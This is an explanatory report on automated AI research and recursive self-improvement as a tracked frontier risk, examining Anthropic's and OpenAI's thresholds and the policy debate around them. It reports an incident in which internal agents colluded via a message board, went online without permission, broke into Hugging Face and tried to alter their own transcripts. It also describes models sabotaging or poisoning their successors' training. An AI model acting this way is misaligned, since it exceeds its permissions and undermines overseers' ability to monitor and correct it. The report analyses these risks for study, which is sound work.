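# Automated AI Research and Self-Improvement as a Tracked Frontier Risk

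## What is automated AI research, and why would anyone track it as a risk?

Automated AI research is AI research and development (R&D) in which AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers would otherwise do. AI R&D covers everything that goes into a better AI model: ideas, experiments, code, data, training and testing. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and predicted an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, opens with this passage. Good's idea stayed abstract for decades, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that it now seems plausible because current systems can program, do mathematics and work coherently for long periods, and AI companies have started to pursue it.

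Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track automated AI research as a risk, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. An open letter about this risk, published on July 28, 2026, was signed by 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In the letter, which Anthropic's Jack Clark reprinted, the signatories warn that AI systems could start to improve so fast that people can no longer understand or control them. They want the means to slow development if necessary but do not ask for a pause. The Decoder reported that they want this because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

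### How a new model is made

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model does well at the tasks its developers set, which can take three months or more. Much of a research team's work is finding better ways to train models.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it got credit for each correct step, not just the final answer. The team designs an experiment on small models, writes the code, and collects or generates the practice problems. Then it runs the experiment, watches for crashes, and compares the result with a model trained the old way. If the gain persists at larger sizes, the change goes into the main training run. Afterwards the team tests what the finished model can do and how safely it behaves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar chain and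 warns that a failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

AI systems can do part of every step, though not equally well. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, divides the work between research engineers, who write code, build datasets and keep experiments running, and research scientists, who form hypotheses and decide which experiments deserve the computing power. AI was adopted first for engineering. One workshop participant from a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, with little explanation.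 Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option that was causing the crashes in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

Developers now also use language models on a very large scale to grade other models' answers and filter training data, jobs that used to need human judgement.

Deciding which research ideas to pursue is harder to automate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment which found that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which of two research ideas will score higher on a benchmark (a standard test). But in mid-2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and at OpenAI people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

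Toner and colleagues divide AI research into levels that rise from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. Full automation would require AI to handle the highest levels, and they caution that little evidence about those levels may appear until shortly before AI reaches them. To allow more detailed tracking, the research group Epoch AI wrote its own list of AI research tasks, because the standard US catalogue of occupations describes them too vaguely to be useful. OpenAI now sorts its researchers' use of AI agents by the six phases in Epoch's list: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

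### Help, replacement, acceleration and recursive self-improvement

Talk of "AI building AI" can refer to four different things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another.

AI can help researchers get more done while they still do the job, or it can replace them by doing a task itself. The gain from such help is called uplift, and it is not guaranteed. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down. In daily work, helping and replacing can be hard to tell apart. If an engineer describes a bug, lets an agent fix it and then reads the fix, the agent has helped with the project but replaced the engineer in writing the fix. Toner and colleagues therefore decline to draw a clean line between the two.

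Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and it can lag far behind both help and replacement. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half ten times faster, the project still needs 55% of the time it needed before, so it goes less than twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude has written more of it.

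Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Definitions differ on how much human help the loop can include. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reserves the term for loops that need no human intervention. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is, which is a fair question because, under Conitzer's definition, the system designs another, better system rather than altering itself.

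Full automation of AI research need not produce Good's intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. Even with AI doing all the research, progress would level off if each new improvement were harder to get than the last. Gains could also compound without full automation. Anthropic describes a future in which this happens while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Some of the dangers below would arise in that future too.

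### Four routes to harm

Faster AI progress can itself do damage. Before releasing a model, a developer has to find out what it can do, work out what could go wrong and build safeguards, and the AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, add that AI may speed up some threats more than their remedies. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. They think defence could keep up in cybersecurity, where both attack and defence are largely digital. Governments might also be slow to notice progress, because companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Toner and colleagues expect faster research to widen the gap between the best model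 inside a company and the best one the public can see.

Theft is another route, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. If that model can do AI research, the thief can use it to develop another model without the original developer's safeguards. The evaluation group METR partly has this in mind when it warns, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), of a "growth or proliferation" of capabilities that outruns oversight. The thief would still need a great many chips, because computing power limits both how many AI researchers can run at once and how many experiments they can do. Theft by a state or a well-funded rival is therefore more worrying than theft by a lone hacker.

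Alignment researchers worry most about the risk from the models themselves. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a model also did the research, it might write its successor's training data, grade the successor's answers or maintain the code that tests it for safety, and it could sabotage any of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a model that could "poison" the development of the next. Anthropic thinks that even without deliberate sabotage, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as they build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control, meaning that they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system.

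Human oversight could weaken at the same time. Automated researchers produce more work per hour for people to review, and people who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap". They also give reasons why the gap might shrink. For instance, AI systems leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which no human employee would accept.

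An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers partial evidence about how real this danger is. The company had assigned roughly 1,200 internal agents to cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. The incident did not involve a model corrupting its successor, but the agents did try to alter the records that people would use to catch them. A developer that hands its research to AI would depend on such records.

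The last route leads to a concentration of power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that feedback loops in AI development could give some actors a big lead in capabilities. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might strike first. If a company's research staff were mostly AI, a handful of people would make its decisions about dangerous systems. The size of the risk depends heavily on how fast the technology spreads. If competitors catch up within months, the lead may not last long enough to use, although rapid spread would make theft and misuse worse.

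### Why it is unlike a weapons risk

Automated AI research does not hurt anyone directly. By contrast, when a model helps someone make a pathogen, the path to harm is short and the person responsible is outside the company. Scribner (2026) similarly says in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that reaching the threshold of recursive self-improvement is not dangerous by itself, and that the fear is of rogue systems people cannot control. METR points out that Meta's safety policy goes further, treating automated AI R&D as something that could strengthen a model's other capabilities rather than as a separate threat.

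The risk from automated AI research arises mostly inside the company developing the model. To reduce weapons risk, a company can make its model refuse certain requests and monitor customers for abuse. But the main users of automated research are the company's own staff, who want the model to do this work. A check at public release may come too late, because the model may already have helped build its successor.

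The ability is also valuable. A company loses little by training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but training it to refuse AI research would also block research on making AI safe. OpenAI makes this argument for its own programme, saying that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. There is some evidence for this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they got much further than two human researchers had. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suspect that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially when a model tries to hide its misbehaviour. Faster AI progress could also bring medical cures years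 sooner.

Experts disagree about how likely the dangerous scenarios are. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he has "a strong expectation" that the recent speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he worries that no one is prepared. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about the risks, the timelines and whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Participants in the Georgetown workshop split into those who expected rapid progress and those who expected an early plateau, and each camp could explain away the evidence that seemed to favour the other. Clear proof may therefore not arrive in time to act on it, so it makes sense to decide beforehand what would count as a warning.

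### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI system could lead to severe harm. From this it derives a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. It then tests whether its models are approaching that threshold. The safeguards usually include tighter security for the model weights and limits on deployment. Most frameworks also name conditions under which the developer would halt deployment or development altogether.

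The first such policy dates from September 2023. By December 2025 METR counted twelve, six of which listed automated AI research as a threat, sometimes under another name. Companies write these policies themselves and can revise them, though California now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. Outsiders would look there first to learn how a particular model measured up against the framework. Because the card comes out with the model, the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

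Governments have drawn up their own lists. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide that sorts the risks of generative AI into twelve categories. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, shows developers how they can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, including those on "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm tied to the most capable general-purpose models.

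## Where does Anthropic set its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold is met when AI could replace the company's whole research staff, or when the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. The threshold is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's frontier safety framework, which the company has revised eight times since September 2023. In those revisions, Anthropic dropped a lower threshold and loosened its commitments for models that reach the higher one.

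### From self-copying models to automated researchers

Anthropic (2023) aimed the first version at catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths, "directly caused" by an AI model. Automated research fits that definition poorly because its harm is indirect. The 2023 threshold for autonomous AI instead covered "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep itself running without human help. Reaching that threshold would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards.

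Anthropic explains most of the later changes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it demoted replication to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no automatic upgrade in safeguards. It had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were, and it now thought replication at that level did not justify the stricter safeguards.

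The same revision introduced the first AI R&D threshold, for systems that can "significantly advance AI development". Anthropic feared that such systems could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to evaluate them. It also saw such systems as an early warning that AI might soon automate research in other fields. Anthropic also stopped using fixed tests that its board approved in advance, because its best tests changed too often. Its staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below each threshold.

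Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect that March, split the threshold into two, each with its own safeguards. A model would reach the first, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the second, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently training uses it.

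The safeguards came from a graduated set of AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic required ASL-3 security, which should stop thieves without state backing. It also required a written case that identified the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, to protect against theft by states, and probably another written case. Anthropic would treat both thresholds as ruled out for any model that could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

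The written case mattered more than the security standard. When Anthropic made a small change to ASL-3 security in May 2025, it explained that its concern at AI R&D-4 was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, a danger that generally did not depend on stolen weights.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but admitted that the threshold was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). To avoid relying on these assessments alone, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

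### The rewrite of 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, because it had come to see such lists as too rigid. It asked instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic justified a deeper change, from firm commitments to plans and recommendations, with an argument about competition discussed below.

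The current policy has no threshold for automating a junior researcher's job. Part of the concern behind AI R&D-4 is now covered by another category, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". This category applies to models with wide access to sensitive systems and enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects models used inside AI companies to be the first to fit this description. The automated R&D threshold is now mainly about speed.

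Readers soon found the new wording ambiguous. Doubling progress could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026. It called this a minor clarification on its website, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. In the same update, Anthropic stated explicitly that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require a pause.

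Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the threshold. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, steady or slowing overall progress does not count as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. Anthropic promises to publish any revision by the day it takes effect. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still treated 3.4 as current in mid-November and found nothing on the policy page dated after August.

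### Taking the version 3.4 test apart

A company can reach the threshold in either of two ways, by replacement or by acceleration.

Replacement means that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the human staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would qualify, but models that cost $10 billion would not. This is a much higher bar than AI R&D-4 because the whole staff includes the people who choose the research directions, while an entry-level researcher mostly carries out other people's plans.

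For the acceleration threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double each of two baseline rates. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The second is the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models while AI contributed little, so a single unusually good release does not raise the baseline. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, rather than extra staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

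These conditions set different standards of proof. Anthropic only has to show that automation plausibly caused the doubling. This makes sense for an early warning, because a company that is hiring, buying chips and adopting AI at the same time will have trouble separating their effects. The word "expect" also lets Anthropic act on a forecast, which is useful because, as Zinner points out, by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expects from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed it.

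#### Why 9x becomes 81x

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective, a 9x "effective scaleup". Two normal years therefore bring 9 × 9 = 81x. Doubling the rate means reaching 81x in one year, not 18x, because the gains multiply rather than add.

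The target is more demanding than it looks because AI that does research does not directly produce more chips. If computing power still only triples, reaching 81x in a year would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, a gain that would normally take three years.

| One year of progress | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective scale-up | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3x | 3x | 9x | normal |
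| Algorithms improve at double the rate | 3x | 9x | 27x | 1.5 times normal |
| Algorithms improve at triple the rate | 3x | 27x | 81x | double |

This also helps explain why doubling researchers' productivity does not meet the threshold. Anthropic reasons that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress, since bottlenecks elsewhere can limit the gain. Even if doubled productivity did make algorithms improve twice as fast, the result in this example would be 27x, well below the threshold. A company could therefore truthfully report that its engineers produce several times as much code as before and still be below the threshold.

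#### Why a constant rate does not count

The same numbers illustrate what Anthropic changed in July. In a hypothetical case, chips become scarce and good ideas harder to find, so the yearly gain would drop from 9x to 3x without AI, but AI tools keep it at 9x. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, since two years at 3x also give 9x. But the overall rate has not changed.

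Anthropic does not count this case because the AI contribution might keep growing only as fast as the other sources of progress shrink, so progress would not accelerate. Excluding it makes sense if the danger is a runaway loop that leaves no time to prepare safeguards, but less sense for sabotage and weakened oversight, which depend more on how much of the work AI does than on how fast progress is. The separate threshold for misaligned systems has to cover those dangers.

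### What follows from crossing it

In version 3.4, Anthropic lists its own plans next to a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out the plans whatever its competitors do, but it writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The plans begin with "moonshot" security research, ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to protect Anthropic's models against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched these projects by April 2026, without waiting for the threshold. It also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. The company plans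 to check Claude's behaviour and goals systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings. It also wants its own testers to become better at getting around Claude's safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out detailed goals for this work, and the company hopes the roadmap will push its departments to coordinate. The goals are public and Anthropic will grade itself on them, but they are "not hard commitments", according to the policy.

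Anthropic's recommendations for the industry say that a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The argument should also cover malicious insiders with full access, including the chief executive, and show that the models do not have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. By this stage AI systems may be producing much of the safety evidence, so Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether the models have manipulated it.

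Anthropic could carry out its plan by logging every training run and searching the logs diligently, and still be unable to show that a state could not steal its models.

#### External review

Crossing the threshold can make external review compulsory. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold and its public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions properly, at least one outside organisation must review the nearly unredacted text. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its reasoning or redactions.

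The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether to go ahead, and the reviewers cannot stop them. The two officials need explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if their case depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers already create. Reviewers can still embarrass a company into caution, but only if they may describe what they found, and Anthropic can prohibit them from disclosing confidential details.

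#### When Anthropic must delay

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

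Neither commitment covers a close race in which one or more competitors have weak safeguards. Yet Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is where a developer would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either commitment applies.

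### The dispute over unilateral commitments

The earlier versions of Anthropic's policy did not depend on what anyone else was doing. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. For AI R&D-5, it required at least protection against theft by states, which is now an industry recommendation.

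The old promise was incomplete because Anthropic had not yet specified what ASL-4 involved. But Anthropic had committed to defining the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Failure to meet those safeguards would then have been a reason not to proceed, even with a competitor close behind.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which choices that are sensible for each party leave everyone worse off. It argues that the overall danger depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on leading models or influence the others. When it made the change, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

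Anthropic's chief executive gives a more hopeful version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company that behaves responsibly can get others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, and he admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

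Critics object most to that admission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He also doubts that safety requires Anthropic to lead, since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place too.

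Anthropic's commercial incentives are another reason for doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus for the company's stock market listing and concluded that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, Anthropic would be deciding whether to delay knowing that a delay would badly hurt its business.

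The collective action argument is a good reason to want rules for the whole industry, but a weaker reason for a company to drop its own limits before those rules exist. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework and other companies followed, which fits Amodei's claim that its example spreads. If so, competitors may also follow Anthropic in withdrawing firm promises. However, a promise to stop protects nobody if the company would abandon it under pressure, and a company that says this openly in its policy at least lets governments plan for it. Much depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise in a close race, which was never tested because Anthropic replaced the promise first.

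#### Waiting periods and other limits

In June 2026, Anthropic acted on its own to limit how Claude Fable 5, a model it had just released to the public, could be used for frontier model development. It has since revised those limits.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. On November 30, he announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wording leaves room for safety research during those two weeks. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic has also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said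 that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. This gap is consistent with Anthropic's current policy, under which it asks more of the industry than it will do alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop, but he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

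Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step". He argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. The company will postpone the next training run further if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

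## What does OpenAI count as AI self-improvement?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines AI self-improvement as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. The framework sets two thresholds, while Anthropic now has one. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a strong engineering assistant would. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, when it outperforms human scientists at AI research or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

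### From model autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put AI research under "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI rated every risk category from Low to Critical. A model would be rated High in autonomy if it could take on open-ended machine learning tasks in a company's working code and make a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a model that uses the company's internal tools to train a new model that is better at editing code.

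A model could reach the Critical level by surviving and replicating in the wild at a profit, by getting its own weights past current security, or by doing AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI's example of the last was a model that finds and confirms a way to get twice as much out of the same computing power. It warned that such a model could set off an intelligence explosion. Under the beta, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if it scored High or below with safeguards in place.

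In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz (2023) was glad the framework existed but thought its Critical thresholds and its High threshold for autonomy were too high.

Version 2, from April 2025, split up model autonomy. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, OpenAI's term for a risk area with defined High and Critical thresholds. The other two Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, and cybersecurity. Replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI said it separated self-improvement from these because it poses a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track, and because it needs different tests.

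The split also appears to have raised the threshold for Critical. Under the beta, a model that could do AI research by itself at an ordinary human level would have been Critical. Version 2 still describes Critical as "fully automated AI R&D", but the definition that follows requires either superhuman ability or a fivefold speed-up.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It took these criteria partly from Meta. OpenAI does not apply them to self-improvement one by one, but its text covers most of them.

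A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. For AI self-improvement, the path is that research speeds up faster than oversight can adapt, and people may eventually lose control of the system.

Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Faster research could cause such harm only indirectly, for example by producing a model with weapons skills that nobody has tested for. The case for calling the risk severe therefore depends on how plausible that causal path is.

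"Net new" is the easiest criterion to meet. It requires that nobody could bring about the outcome with tools such as those available in 2021 and without frontier AI.

The next criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is harder to meet. A research speed-up takes months and a company could in principle stop it, so the case depends on the harm being irremediable. OpenAI says only "potentially irremediable", which seems fair, since a loss of control might be impossible to reverse but a speed-up that people noticed in time could be reversed.

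Measurability is the criterion that AI self-improvement meets least well. It requires tests that closely track the potential for harm, but OpenAI's tests give a model individual research tasks, while the danger depends on how much the whole company speeds up. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, described the Tracked Categories as having "mature evaluations". By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced older self-improvement tests, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Models were close to the maximum score on one of them, and another contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions.

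### Which version is in force

Version 2 still appears to be in force in December 2026, almost 20 months after OpenAI published it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is working on a replacement, but OpenAI does not seem to have published one. The Astra system card from September still uses the version 2 thresholds.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and EU rules. OpenAI (2026) said the first document "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document puts self-improvement under loss of control and sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers. A model in the top tier outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works by itself for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that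 it is evading control. Because the tiers combine capability with stealth, a highly capable automated researcher that hid nothing might not fit the top one.

### The High threshold

A model counts as High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The fixed baseline matters because researchers get used to better tools. If the baseline moved, each new model might look like a small step even if the total gain since 2024 was large.

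This threshold measures how much AI helps researchers who keep their jobs, rather than whether it replaces them. The help is hard to quantify. Giving every researcher an assistant would roughly double the research workforce, but the gain in output would depend on how much of the work was held up by a shortage of engineers and how much by a shortage of chips. OpenAI does not say how it would estimate this gain.

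OpenAI intends High as an early milestone, at which self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. But in June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) already reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models High. The two statements are compatible, since early signs need not amount to giving every researcher the equivalent of an engineer, but they suggest that models reach High some way after self-improvement begins.

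In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern" (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). An intern is well short of a mid-career engineer, and the Astra card, published the same month, put that model below High too. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI also published that month, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to stay in the loop. OpenAI is therefore deliberately working towards an ability that its own framework treats as grounds for a halt.

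### The Critical threshold

A model is Critical if it meets either of two indicators. OpenAI calls "a superhuman research-scientist agent" the leading indicator because such an agent could exist before its work has sped anything up. To meet the lagging indicator, the model must cause a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace must hold for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. A generation in 2024 therefore took about 20 weeks.

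Suppose progress runs at the 2024 pace until January 4, 2027, then jumps to exactly five times that pace and stays there. Suppose also that AI clearly caused the jump and that OpenAI notices each new generation at once. How much progress occurs before the indicator is met then depends on what "several months" means.

| If "several months" means | The indicator fires on | Generations completed | Time for the same progress at the 2024 pace |
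|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | March 29, 2027 | 3 | 60 weeks (1.2 years) |
| 24 weeks | June 21, 2027 | 6 | 120 weeks (2.3 years) |
| 36 weeks | September 13, 2027 | 9 | 180 weeks (3.5 years) |

The pace would probably build up gradually, which would delay the indicator further. If progress first ran at three times the 2024 pace for a year, another three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace would occur before the count began. A company that finished a generation every five weeks, four times the 2024 pace, would never trigger the lagging indicator, even though it would complete about ten generations a year.

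### What each level requires

The only specific safeguard OpenAI lists for a model rated High in self-improvement is security controls that meet its High standard. The controls include strict limits on who can access a model, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. OpenAI does not specify which attackers the controls must stop.

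This kind of security mainly protects against theft and does less to prevent sabotage by the model itself. For models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but its entry for self-improvement doesn't include this requirement. A "potential response" that OpenAI lists elsewhere in the framework, under long-range autonomy, would partly fill this gap by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in any category.

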